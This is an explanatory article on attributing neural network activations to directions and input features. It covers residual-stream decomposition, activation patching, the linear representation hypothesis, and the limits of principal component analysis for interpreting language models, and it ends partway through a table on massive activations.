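# Attributing neural network activations to directions and input features

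## What does it mean to attribute a network's internal activity?

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. In between, it computes long lists of numbers. Developers decide how the network learns, but not what those numbers come to represent. Attributing this internal activity means linking it to something a person can name: a pattern that many inputs share, a particular word or patch of pixels, or a change in the output.

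*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, traces the practice of attributing a network's internal activity back to the 1980s and to a 1991 study by Elman. Elman gave a small network sentences one word at a time and followed its internal activity with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. Much of the current interest comes from safety research, because two networks can give the same answers for different reasons, and testing only their answers will not reveal the difference.

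### Activation vectors and directions

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes the numbers from the layer before, multiplies them by weights (the numbers that training adjusts), adds up the results and usually applies a simple nonlinear rule, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. Each resulting number is the activation of one unit, and the full list for one input is the layer's activation vector. Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and compute a separate activation vector for every token at every layer.

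An activation vector with two numbers can be drawn as a point on a sheet of paper. One with a thousand numbers is a point in a thousand-dimensional space, where the same geometry applies. A direction in that space is a vector of length 1. We measure how far an activation vector extends along a direction by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the products. This sum, called the dot product, is the length of the activation vector's projection onto the direction, with a minus sign if the projection points the opposite way.

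The projection of the activation vector (3, 1) onto the direction (0.6, 0.8) is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. Its projection onto the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6) is 2.4 − 0.6 = 1.8. Together, the two projections preserve all the information in the original vector, because 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) + 1.8 × (0.8, −0.6) = (3, 1). A single unit's activation is the projection onto (1, 0) or (0, 1).

Directions that combine several units matter because a nameable property may not correspond to any single unit. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates the idea with photographs of different cats, whose activation vectors lie close together because they all score high along directions for properties such as furriness and pointed ears.

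### The residual stream

This geometry is especially useful for transformers, the design behind most current language models, because each layer adds to a token's vector instead of replacing it. The vector starts as an embedding, a list of numbers that the model looks up for that token. Every layer then makes two additions. An attention block adds information from the tokens the model has read so far, and a feedforward block adds the result of transforming each token's vector separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel, since it does no processing itself and all the layers communicate through it. The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

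Because the stream is a sum, its projection onto a direction can be split into contributions from each part. Suppose a token's embedding is (1, 0), the attention block adds (0.5, 2) and the feedforward block adds (−0.5, 1). The stream is now (1, 3), and its projection onto (0.6, 0.8) is 3.0. Of that, 0.6 came from the embedding, 1.9 from attention and 0.5 from the feedforward block. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) applies the same method to the output. At the end of the stream, the model multiplies the vector by a final matrix to get a score, or logit, for every token it might produce next, so each logit also divides into one share per block. However, the blocks rescale the vector before they use it, by a factor that depends on the vector itself, and the contributions add up to the total only if that factor is held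 fixed.

If we rotated the residual stream's whole space and adjusted every matrix that touches it to match, the model's behavior would be unchanged, so there is no particular reason to expect the 57th number in the stream to mean anything by itself. Inside a feedforward block, however, a rotation would change the result, because the nonlinear function acts on each unit separately. Ferrando and colleagues reserve the word "neuron" for these units.

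### Input features and internal features

The word "feature" causes confusion in this literature because it has two meanings. An input feature is a part of the input, such as a pixel, a token, or a column of a table. An internal feature is a property of the input that the network represents in its activations. In the prompt "The Colosseum is in", the word "Colosseum" is an input feature. A model that continues with "Rome" may well represent something like "Italy", which would be an internal feature even though no token in the prompt is "Italy".

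The double meaning has a history. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe separate research communities, one scoring parts of the input and another scoring parts of the network, that worked largely in isolation and ended up with different words for similar ideas. (A further community scores training examples, which is a different subject.)

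Researchers also have no settled definition of an internal feature. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three working definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition* and warn against committing to one too early. Barez and colleagues use a fairly demanding definition, in which a feature is a geometric structure in the activations that both predicts when a concept is present and causally affects what the model does with that concept. A pattern could easily meet only one of these conditions.

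### Three questions about one photograph

A researcher who says that an activation "is about" something may be answering any of three questions. Which directions describe a set of activations? Which inputs made an activation large? How much does an activation change the output? An invented example shows how much the answers can differ.

Suppose a network classifies photographs as "cat" or "no cat", and its last layer before the output has two units, one that responds to brightness and one that responds to pointed ears. The output score is 0.1 times the brightness unit's activation plus 2 times the ear unit's activation. A score above 2.5 means "cat".

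| Photograph | Brightness unit | Ear unit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat in snow | 9 | 2 | 4.9 |
| Cat at night | 1 | 2 | 4.1 |
| Empty snowfield | 9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Empty street at night | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |

The set is usually described by its variance, the average squared distance from the mean. The brightness unit has a mean of 5 and every photograph lies 4 away from it, so its variance is 16. The ear unit has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1. Brightness therefore accounts for 16/17, or 94%, of the total variance.

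Covariance extends the measure to pairs of units. For each photograph, we multiply the two units' deviations from their means, then average these products over all the photographs. The result is positive if the units rise and fall together and negative if one rises as the other falls. Here the products are 4, −4, −4 and 4, so the covariance is zero. If we keep only the cat in snow and the empty street, the covariance is 4, because the bright picture is also the one with the cat. The variances and covariances together determine the variance along every direction, including slanted ones.

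To find which inputs made an activation large, we take one photograph and trace the activation back to its pixels. In the picture of the cat in snow, the brightness unit reached 9 because of the snow. A common tool for this is the gradient, the rate at which one quantity changes when another changes very slightly and everything else stays fixed. If lightening one pixel by 0.01 raises the brightness unit by 0.0005, the gradient of the unit with respect to that pixel is 0.05. Computing the gradients for all the pixels takes little computation, because it needs only a single backward pass through the layers, but strictly they describe only tiny changes. Tracing an activation to the input can also show that a unit's label is wrong. If a photograph of a gabled house raised the ear unit, the pixels responsible would be on the roof, and "ear unit" would be a poor name.

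Measuring the effect on the output means looking forwards, from the activations to the score. The gradient of the score is 0.1 with respect to the brightness unit and 2 with respect to the ear unit, the reverse of their ranking by variance. Brightness accounts for nearly all the variation among these activations, and snow produced the largest activation in the picture of the cat, but neither does much to explain why the network answered "cat". Trained networks can show a similar mismatch between variance and effect on the output. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports a network that classified two properties of its input equally well, though one took up far more of the variance than the other.

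The questions are easy to confuse because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, the same few techniques are used to score both inputs and internal parts. For example, the gradient of an activation with respect to a pixel is calculated in almost the same way as the gradient of the output with respect to an activation. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, find a related confusion in work on language models, between claims that a representation forms and claims that the model uses it. Evidence for the first claim doesn't support the second, because an activation vector can contain information that no later layer uses.

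### Ablation and activation patching

A gradient predicts the effect of changing an activation. Researchers can also measure this effect directly through ablation, which means replacing the activation with zero, or with its average over many inputs, and running the rest of the network from there. For the cat in snow, setting the brightness unit to zero lowers the score from 4.9 to 4.0, and the answer remains "cat". Setting the ear unit to zero lowers the score to 0.9 and changes the answer.

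Any measure of how much an activation contributed compares it with a baseline value that replaces it, and a different baseline can give a different number. If the ear unit is set to its average of 1 instead of zero, the score falls only to 2.9, which still counts as a cat. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly more principled because an activation of zero has no special meaning. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) also warns that zeros typically put a network into states unlike those it normally produces. It instead draws replacements from the network's own activations on other inputs and averages the effects.

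Ablation works on directions as well as units. To remove the direction (0.6, 0.8) from the activation vector (3, 1), subtract 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8). The result is (1.44, −1.08). Its projection onto the removed direction is zero, and its projection onto (0.8, −0.6) is still 1.8.

Activation patching replaces an activation with its value on another input that the researcher chooses. In Heimersheim and Nanda's Colosseum example, the researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations. The researcher then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", replaces one layer's output with the saved version, and measures how the logits for "Paris" and "Rome" change. This is repeated for each layer. A large shift towards "Paris" indicates that information about the landmark passes through the patched layer.

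Patching is more controlled than ablation. The activations for the Colosseum sentence also reflect that the text is in English and states a fact about a location, and ablation may damage any of this information. The two prompts used for patching share these properties and differ only in the landmark. If the saved activations had come from an Italian version of the sentence, the experiment would have measured the effect of changing the language. Patching only measures the effects of differences between the two inputs, so it does not detect components that respond to both in the same way.

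### The assumption that features are directions

Most methods of attribution to directions rest on an assumption that researchers call the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that each internal feature has its own direction in activation space, and that an activation vector is the sum of those directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present:

activation vector ≈ s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + s₃d₃ + …

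Here d₁ is the direction for one feature and s₁ is its strength on the current input, a notation close to the one in *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026). The strengths may depend on the input in very complicated ways. Elhage and colleagues stress in *Toy Models of Superposition* that only the step from features to activation vector is linear.

If the assumption holds, the arithmetic above can be interpreted in terms of features. Suppose the direction (0.6, 0.8) represents "landmark" and (0.8, −0.6) represents "Italy". Projecting the activation vector (3, 1) onto each direction then shows that it contains "landmark" at strength 2.6 and "Italy" at strength 1.8. Doubling the strength of "Italy" changes the vector to (4.44, −0.08) and leaves "landmark" at 2.6. The features separate this cleanly only because their directions are perpendicular. When directions overlap, as they must if a network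 stores more features than it has dimensions, each projection also picks up a little of the other features.

Elhage and colleagues argue that linear operations make up the vast majority of a network's computation, so it is natural for the network to represent information in a linear format. Word embeddings provide further but inconsistent evidence. In a well-known example, subtracting the vector for "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen". But Lee and colleagues note that GloVe, a widely used set of word embeddings, scored 75% on one test of such analogies and below 30% on a larger one.

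The hypothesis is also ambiguous. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) distinguishes the claim that features lie along one-dimensional directions from the claim that they add and scale. The first can hold without the second, for instance if positions along a direction encode a map coordinate, where doubling the value gives a different place rather than more of the same thing. The hypothesis has both a strong version, that all features are linear, and a weak version, that some are. A single counterexample refutes the strong version. Lee and colleagues complain that the weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because its defenders can always reply that a nonlinear feature was not among the "some".

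Their remedy is to name the model, the layer, the feature and the data each time. The choice of feature alone can change how accurately a linear model reads the activations. In one experiment they cite, researchers trained a network on records of the board game Othello and then used a linear model to try to read the state of the board from its activations. The linear model was right only 62 to 75% of the time when classifying pieces as black or white, but its accuracy reached 99% when classifying them as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent.

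Lee and colleagues counted 447 new papers in 2025 that used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis", up from 11 in 2023, and found that a substantial fraction assume the hypothesis to justify their methods. The hypothesis is still an empirical claim, and several experiments described later test it directly.

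## How does principal component analysis assign activations to directions?

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which data varies most. Researchers often try it first because it needs no labels or guesses about what the network represents. The statistician Karl Pearson described the method in 1901, and it works the same way on activations as on any other table of numbers.

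### From activation vectors to a named component

Suppose a layer has two units, and four equally common inputs produce the activation vectors (3, 0), (3, 2), (−3, 0) and (−3, 2). We first subtract their mean, (0, 1), so that each vector describes how one input's activations differ from the average. We then form the covariance matrix, which has each unit's variance on the diagonal and the covariances between units elsewhere. The variances here are 9 and 1. The covariance is zero because the products of the two units' deviations, −3, 3, 3 and −3, sum to zero.

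The variance along a direction (a, b) is therefore 9a² + b². A direction has length 1, so b² = 1 − a² and the variance equals 1 + 8a². This is largest when a is 1 or −1, which makes (1, 0) the first principal component, with a variance of 9. The second is the perpendicular direction (0, 1), with a variance of 1. The first component explains 90% of the total variance.

With thousands of units, the same search needs a general formula. If C is the covariance matrix and v is a direction, the variance along v is vᵀCv. At the direction of greatest variance, turning v very slightly must not increase this value. The gradient of vᵀCv is 2Cv, so Cv cannot have any part perpendicular to v, because turning v that way would increase the variance. Cv must then be a multiple of v:

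Cv = λv

The vectors that satisfy this equation are the eigenvectors of C, and the λ for each is its eigenvalue. The variance along an eigenvector equals its eigenvalue. PCA ranks the eigenvectors by eigenvalue, and the fraction of variance a component explains is its eigenvalue divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues.

Projecting the centered vectors onto the components gives each input a score on each one:

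| Activation vector | After subtracting the mean | Score on first component | Score on second component |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | (3, −1) | 3 | −1 |
| (3, 2) | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 |
| (−3, 0) | (−3, −1) | −3 | −1 |
| (−3, 2) | (−3, 1) | −3 | 1 |

If we keep only the first score and add the mean back, (3, 0) and (3, 2) both become (3, 1). The average squared error is 1, which equals the variance we discarded. Each centered vector's squared length is its squared score plus its squared error, so the direction that captures the most variance also leaves the smallest average squared error of any single direction.

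To name a component, a researcher reads the inputs with the highest and lowest scores and looks for a difference between them. Suppose the two inputs that score 3 are questions and the two that score −3 are statements. "Question versus statement" would be a sensible name. But if both questions are also short and both statements long, "length" fits equally well, and the scores alone don't determine which name is right. The researcher would have to add long questions and short statements to tell the two apart.

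Anyone can repeat the computation of the components and scores and get the same result, except that the signs may differ, since (−1, 0) is as good an answer as (1, 0). Naming a component is a human judgment. Researchers also make several judgments before the computation starts, and these can change the components.

### Centering and whitening

Without centering, the first component may simply point towards the mean. Suppose we add 10 to the second unit's activation on every input, which gives (3, 10), (3, 12), (−3, 10) and (−3, 12). The differences between inputs are unchanged, so ordinary PCA still returns (1, 0). If we don't subtract the mean, we use average squares instead of variances, which are 9 for the first unit and 122 for the second. The first component becomes (0, 1) and accounts for 93% of the total, even though the second unit varies much less than the first.

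A researcher also has to decide which mean to subtract. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, studied the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with 32 layers. They recorded the vector of each text's last token before every attention block and every feedforward block, pooled the vectors from all 64 points and subtracted a single mean. They also found that activations grow larger in later layers. Subtracting a single mean leaves such differences between layers in the data, where they count as variance. This suited their aim of following a vector's path through the network.

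A researcher studying differences between texts would subtract a separate mean for each layer. In the two-unit example, suppose the vectors that start with 3 come from a late layer and those that start with −3 come from an early one. Subtracting each layer's mean leaves only (0, −1) and (0, 1), so the first component changes from (1, 0) to (0, 1) and explains 100% of the variance.

Whitening goes further and rescales the activations so that every direction has a variance of 1. In our example, this means dividing the first unit by 3, which turns the four centered vectors into (1, −1), (1, 1), (−1, −1) and (−1, 1). PCA can't rank directions in whitened data because they all have the same variance, but whitening is useful for other purposes, such as measuring distances. *Rethinking the Harmonic Loss via Non-Euclidean Distance Layers* (Miller-Golub, Coil and colleagues, 2026) describes the Mahalanobis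 distance, which is ordinary distance in a whitened space. By this measure, a vector 3 away from the mean along the first unit in our example is as unusual as one 1 away along the second. The paper notes that this distance can help when features are correlated or have different scales, but that estimating and inverting the covariance matrix takes a lot of computation in high dimensions.

A milder option is to divide each unit by its own standard deviation and leave the correlations alone. This has a drawback in the residual stream, where individual units have no special status. If we rotate the space, the components from ordinary PCA rotate with it and still describe the same patterns, but if we rescale each unit first, the patterns PCA finds depend on the rotation.

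### Which activations go in

PCA describes only the activations a researcher collects. If the example contained just (3, 2) and (−3, 0), the first component would be the slanted direction (0.95, 0.32), and it would explain all the variance, even though the network would be the same. With a language model, the researcher chooses the texts, layers and token positions. Some researchers run PCA on differences between paired examples, or first weight activations by their relevance to the output.

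Researchers may also average the activations, as Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) did in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*. They studied gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as it played a game with four buttons. One button showed red 90% of the time, and the others showed red 50% of the time. The model pressed buttons for 15 rounds and then had to say which one was biased. The researchers recorded 50 games at low reasoning effort and 50 at high. In every round, they averaged the residual stream over the last five tokens of the model's written reasoning, which gave a vector of 2,880 numbers at each of 24 layers.

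Before running PCA, they averaged again, this time across all the games in which the model had made the same choice in the same round. They did this separately for each layer and effort level. With the final answer counted as a round, there were 16 rounds and four choices, so each analysis used 64 vectors. They reasoned that PCA on individual games would mix variance from games, layers and conditions, and obscure the changes from round to round. In the layer they examined, the first component explained 27.8% of the variance at low effort and 19.6% at high effort. The first four together explained about 64% and 61%.

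These are shares of the variance among 64 averages, so we can infer little from them about how well four directions would describe a single game. The second averaging step removed any differences between games that shared a round and a choice. In the two-unit example, if we average (3, 0) with (3, 2) and (−3, 0) with (−3, 2), the first component explains 100% of the variance instead of 90%. The study's averages were also fairly noisy. Fifty games divided among four choices come to 12 or 13 games per average, and less popular choices had fewer, but PCA gives every average the same weight. The procedure makes sense for studying rounds and choices, but the result isn't evidence that they dominate the model's activations in general.

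Guiomar and colleagues used the components to plot the activations over one game in which the evidence shifted from button C to button A around round 11. At high effort, the activations started near the average for choosing C and settled near the average for choosing A from round 14. At low effort, they stayed near the average for C throughout. The researchers measured the distances to these averages in the full 2,880-dimensional space, so the finding does not depend on the dimensions the PCA plot omits. However, it comes from a single game, and they describe the evidence as correlational.

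### How many components to keep

PCA returns as many components as there are dimensions, or one fewer than the number of vectors if that is smaller. Most researchers keep only the first few. A common rule is to keep enough components to explain a fixed share of the variance, but the share is arbitrary. In the two-unit example, a 90% threshold keeps one component and a 95% threshold keeps both.

Miller-Golub and colleagues treat needing few components to reach 90% of the variance as a sign that an image classifier's activations are more interpretable. For language models, they also calculate an effective rank, which needs no threshold. This is the exponential of the entropy of the variance shares. It ranges from 1, when one direction has all the variance, to the number of dimensions, when all directions have equal shares. For two directions with shares of 90% and 10%, the effective rank is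 1.38.

Course notes from SOCR, a statistics education project at the University of Michigan, list other rules for choosing how many components to keep. Parallel analysis keeps components that explain more variance than the corresponding components of random data of the same size. The broken-stick rule keeps components that explain a larger share of the variance than expected if the total were divided at random. Cross-validated reconstruction keeps the number of components that best predicts held-out values. None of these rules uses the network's output, so a discarded component may still affect that output.

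### Perpendicular and arbitrary axes

Principal components are always perpendicular, whether or not the network's features are. Suppose a layer represents two uncorrelated features along the overlapping directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the strength of each has a variance of 1. The covariance matrix then has 1.36 and 0.64 on its diagonal and 0.48 elsewhere. Its first eigenvector is (0.89, 0.45), which lies halfway between the two features and explains 80% of the variance. The second is (0.45, −0.89), which measures the difference between them, so neither component matches either feature. An input can score high on the first component because it contains either feature, so the top-scoring inputs would look like a mixture, and a researcher might invent a broad name to cover both.

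Barez and colleagues suggest that PCA may be poorly suited to activations partly because the underlying features often correlate or overlap. In benchmarks they cite, PCA did worse than most other methods at detecting concepts and at steering a model's output. The methods that beat it included sparse autoencoders, which rebuild each activation vector from a few directions in a large learned set. PCA did better than sparse autoencoders in some tests of locating information inside a model, but generally did worse than simple methods that use labels.

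The components also depend only on the covariances. Dyer and Kording (2023) illustrate this in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, a commentary for neuroscientists, with three sets of points that have the same principal components: an oval cloud, several separate clouds, and a line drawing of a dinosaur. PCA summarizes the oval cloud completely, but for the dinosaur it returns two perpendicular axes unrelated to the drawing's shape.

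When two components have the same variance, even their directions are arbitrary. If the second unit in our example were always 3 above or below its mean instead of 1, the variance would be 9 in every direction, and any perpendicular pair of axes would be correct. Exact ties are rare in real activations, but near-ties are common among later components. A slightly different sample of texts can then swap the order of two components or rotate both. The plane they span is more stable than either axis, so it is safer to interpret the plane than to name each axis separately.

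### Waves from smooth data

PCA produces wave-shaped components from any data in which neighboring values resemble each other. Take three units in a row, each with a variance of 1. Adjacent units have a covariance of 0.5 and the outer two have a covariance of zero. The components are:

| Component | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 57% |
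| Second | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 | 33% |
| Third | 0.50 | −0.71 | 0.50 | 10% |

The first component is a single hump, the second changes sign once and the third changes sign twice. These waves come entirely from the similarity between neighbors, not from any oscillation in the data.

Dyer and Kording were commenting on a 2023 study by Maxwell Shinn, which showed that such phantom oscillations arise when signals are smooth in time or space, or when the same brief signal occurs at shifted times. They add that PCA on images also returns waves for the same reason. Park (2024) derives a related result in *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* for physical systems on a grid whose statistics are the same at every position. The components for these systems correspond to the waves of a Fourier transform, which splits a signal into regular oscillations.

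Even a sequence of random steps produces waves. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, examined a popular way to visualize training, which is to record a network's weights after each step and plot their path on the first two principal components. They worked out what the plot would look like for a random walk, where each step is independent of the ones before. For a long walk in a space with far more dimensions than the walk has steps, component number k explains this share of the variance:

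6 / (π²k²)

In a high-dimensional random walk, the first principal component explains about 61% of the variance and the second about 15%, even though the walk has no preferred direction. The walk's position along component k follows a cosine with k half-waves, so plotting one component against another gives a smooth, looping curve. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions closely matched these predictions.

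Random steps in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular to each other and about equally long. The distance between two points on a random walk therefore depends only on how many steps separate them, so the principal components reflect only each point's place in the sequence. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein found that the variances of the principal components from training ResNet-50, an image classifier, resembled those of a random walk with a steady drift. Their experiments concerned weights rather than activations, but the derivation applies to any sequence of vectors that builds up through many independent changes.

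When activations form a sequence, a smooth curve on a plot or a few components that explain most of the variance are therefore weak evidence of structure. A random walk moves from one end of its first component to the other, much as a model's activations would appear to do if the model changed its answer. This is a reason to give the distances in the button-game study more weight than the plotted path. A real progression can produce the same shapes, so wave-shaped components do not rule one out. Running the same analysis on a random walk of equal length would show how much of the pattern goes beyond what a random walk produces.

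### Methods that optimize something else

Canonical correlation analysis compares two sets of activations for the same inputs, for example from two layers or two networks. It finds the pair of directions, one in each set, whose scores correlate most strongly, then repeats the search for further pairs whose scores are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. Correlation ignores scale, so a direction with little variance can come first. Suppose a second layer has one unit whose activations on our four inputs are 0, 0.2, 0 and 0.2. Canonical correlation analysis would match it with (0, 1) in the first layer, with a correlation of 1, although that direction has only 10% of the first layer's variance. The method needs many inputs, because it can usually find perfect correlations in pure noise if a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs.

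Independent component analysis treats activations as mixtures of separate sources and looks for directions that make the recovered sources statistically independent, so that the value of one gives no information about the others. It usually whitens the data first, then uses the shape of the scores to choose among the tied directions. In the whitened example, the scores along (1, 0) are all 1 or −1. Along the diagonal (0.71, 0.71), they are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41, which is closer to a bell curve. Mixtures tend to be more bell-shaped than their sources, so the method picks the least bell-shaped directions, which here are the two units. The source directions need not be perpendicular in the original space, but the standard version finds no more sources than there are dimensions and fails if the sources are bell-shaped. Barez and colleagues report that early studies of network activations found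 no gain in interpretability over sparse autoencoders. In a 2026 study, Liu and Han reached comparable performance and attributed the earlier results to implementations unsuited to such data.

Non-negative matrix factorization approximates each activation vector as a sum of learned directions, each scaled by a strength. It minimizes squared error and allows no negative numbers in the directions or strengths. Contributions therefore cannot cancel, and the directions often correspond to recognizable parts. For the vectors (2, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 2), it returns (1, 0) and (0, 1), the two parts from which all three are built. The first principal component of the same data is (0.71, −0.71), the contrast between the parts. The standard method cannot handle a residual stream, where many activations are negative. Barez and colleagues say that most work on networks uses a variant called semi-non-negative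 factorization, which allows negative numbers in the directions but not in their strengths. It has matched sparse autoencoders in small evaluations, but few systematic comparisons exist on a larger scale.

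## Does a high-variance direction matter to the network?

PCA does not use the network's output, so even the first component may have no effect on that output. Experiments on trained networks have found cases where variance is a reasonable guide to a direction's effect on the output, and others where high-variance directions have very little effect.

### Variance and sensitivity

In the two-unit example from the previous section, the activation vectors are (3, 0), (3, 2), (−3, 0) and (−3, 2), and the first unit accounts for 90% of the variance. Suppose the network's output is

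y = 2 × second unit

The four outputs are then 0, 4, 0 and 4. Fixing the first unit at its mean of 0 leaves the outputs unchanged, while fixing the second unit at its mean of 1 makes y equal 2 for every input. The output therefore depends entirely on the second unit's direction, which has 10% of the variance.

We can also change the ranking without changing the function. If we divide the first unit's activations by 10, the outputs are still 0, 4, 0 and 4, but the unit's variance falls from 9 to 0.09. The first component now lies along the second unit, which explains 1/1.09 of the variance, or about 92%.

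Rescaling a unit can change its variance without changing the network's output, even if the network uses that unit. Suppose y = first unit + 2 × second unit. If we divide the first unit by 10 and raise its weight from 1 to 10, every output stays the same. This also works for units that replace negative numbers with zero, because dividing by 10 before the replacement gives the same result as dividing after it. A unit's variance therefore depends partly on how training happened to split the scale between the weights before the unit and the weights after it. Directions in the residual stream can be rescaled less freely, because the blocks rescale each vector by a factor that depends on the vector's size.

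When the output is a weighted sum of activations, we can calculate exactly how much each component contributes. Let w be the list of weights, v₁ the first component and λ₁ the variance along it. The scores on different components are uncorrelated, so their contributions to the variance of the output add up:

variance of y = λ₁(w · v₁)² + λ₂(w · v₂)² + …

For y = first unit + 2 × second unit, the variance of y is 9 × 1² + 1 × 2² = 13. If we divide the first unit by 10 and multiply its weight by 10, it still contributes 0.09 × 10² = 9. PCA ranks components by their variance λ alone, but a direction's contribution also depends on the output's squared sensitivity to it, which the activations don't determine.

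### An easy feature and a hard one

Training doesn't set these scales at random, so variance and importance might still be correlated in practice. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) tested this in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* by training networks on features that were equally important by design. In their simplest experiment, they trained a small network with 32 binary inputs to compute two features, each with its own output. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The remaining inputs were noise.

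The trained network classified both features perfectly on new inputs. To measure how strongly it represented each feature, the researchers used linear regression to predict the activation vectors from the feature's value and calculated the share of variance explained. In the last layer before the output, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only around 5%, according to the 2025 follow-up by Lampinen and colleagues. A plot of the first two principal components showed two separate clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, but the hard feature was not visible. Anyone relying on the plot would therefore think the network's computation was much simpler than it was.

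The researchers then kept only the top components and ran the rest of the network. With two components, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly. It did no better than chance on the hard feature until they kept at least four. When they dropped the top components instead, performance fell less on the hard feature than on the easy one. When they trained networks on additional easy features, the hard feature moved to later components.

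They also checked that the network used what the regressions had found. For each feature, they took the predicted activation vector with the feature present and subtracted the one with it absent, then added or subtracted multiples of this difference from the network's activations. This flipped the network's answer for that feature on every test input without changing its answer for the other feature, except when they made extremely large changes along the hard feature's direction. Smaller changes were enough to flip the hard feature's answers, because the activations for its two values are closer together.

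Variance can also mislead researchers who compare networks. One common method checks whether two networks treat the same pairs of inputs as similar. By this measure, a network that had learned to compute both the easy and the hard feature looked very much like one trained only on the easy feature and very different from one trained only on the hard feature.

### Why the easy feature takes up more variance

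One cause is that networks learn easy features first, and features learned first tend to take up more variance. The easy feature had a large head start in this experiment, since a linear classifier could read it from the same layer of the untrained network with at least 98% accuracy. Its variance also kept growing long after the network had learned it, especially while the network was learning the hard feature. When Lampinen and colleagues trained a network on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still took up more variance.

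The other cause is that a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways. For example, it can compute "exactly one of X and Y is true" as "at least one is true, and not both", or as "X without Y, or Y without X". These methods have different intermediate results, and no linear transformation turns one set into the other. A regression on the final answer can miss such intermediate results even if the network represents them strongly. To account for this, the researchers regressed the activations on every possible pattern of the four relevant inputs. The gap remained large when the network had learned both features together, but it vanished, and in some cases slightly reversed, when the network had learned the hard feature first.

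Features present in 10% of the training data also explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that networks learn common features earlier because they receive more training on them, but part of the gap follows from how variance is calculated. A yes-or-no feature that is present in a fraction p of inputs and shifts the activation vector by a fixed distance D adds a variance of p(1 − p)D². That is 0.25D² for a feature present in 50% of inputs and 0.09D² for one present in 10%, even if the network represents both in the same way.

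The bias towards easy features has exceptions. When networks were fully trained with the Adam algorithm and a moderate amount of dropout, which switches off random units during training, the hard feature accounted for slightly more variance than the easy one. In image classifiers with residual connections, an object's shape accounted for more variance than its color when each picture showed one object, although the classifiers learned color sooner. Researchers therefore can't correct for the bias by assuming that the hardest feature always has the least variance.

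Lampinen and colleagues (2025) add the extreme case of homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data without decrypting it. A server could add up encrypted salaries and return an encrypted total that only the owner of the key can read. Every intermediate result is also encrypted, so someone examining the server's memory would find no readable trace of the salaries, even though the calculation depends on them. The example shows that a system can use information without representing it in any simple format. It isn't evidence that neural networks do this. The researchers note that such encryption is generally too slow for many practical uses, and they suspect that similar constraints push networks towards simpler formats.

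### Massive activations in language models

Language models contain a few activations so large that they can dominate any calculation of variance. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, call an activation massive if its size exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. The largest they list in the residual stream of LLaMA2-7B is 2,622, compared with a median size of 0.2. The model has at most four massive activations in a text, always in the same two dimensions, at the first token and at the first period or line break.

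A single such token can determine the first principal component. Suppose one unit is 2,500 at the first token of a 1,000-token text and zero everywhere else, which gives it a variance of about 6,240. If 4,000 other units each have a variance of 0.25, their variances add up to 1,000, so the one unit accounts for 86% of the total. The first component would then separate the first token from all the others and reveal nothing about the text's content.

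Restricting the analysis to massive activations doesn't solve the problem. Across 100 texts, the largest activation in LLaMA2-7B had a mean of 2,557 and a standard deviation of 141. This spread is small relative to the mean, but ordinary activations in the same comparison had standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.6, so the largest activation had more than 50,000 times their variance.

To test whether this large variation from text to text matters, Sun and colleagues replaced the massive activations with their means at the layer where they first appear. The replacement had almost no effect. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, stayed at 5.47 on Wikipedia text. A perplexity of 5 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. Average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests went from 68.95% to 68.94%.

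Setting the same activations to zero instead made perplexity too large for the computer to represent and reduced accuracy to 36.75%. Zeroing an equal number of activations of about median size did no harm. The model evidently depends on the massive activations being present but not on their exact values. Sun and colleagues compare them to a bias, the constant that a layer adds regardless of its input. In later layers, the other tokens attend mostly to the tokens with massive activations and receive nearly the same vector from them each time. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) likewise finds that the whole activation vector at such a token is highly consistent across layers and inputs.

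Whether the model can do without these activations depends on the model. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the test on a wider range of models and included the special marker that normally opens a text. These are some of their perplexities on Wikipedia text:

| Model | Original | Set to zero | Set to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
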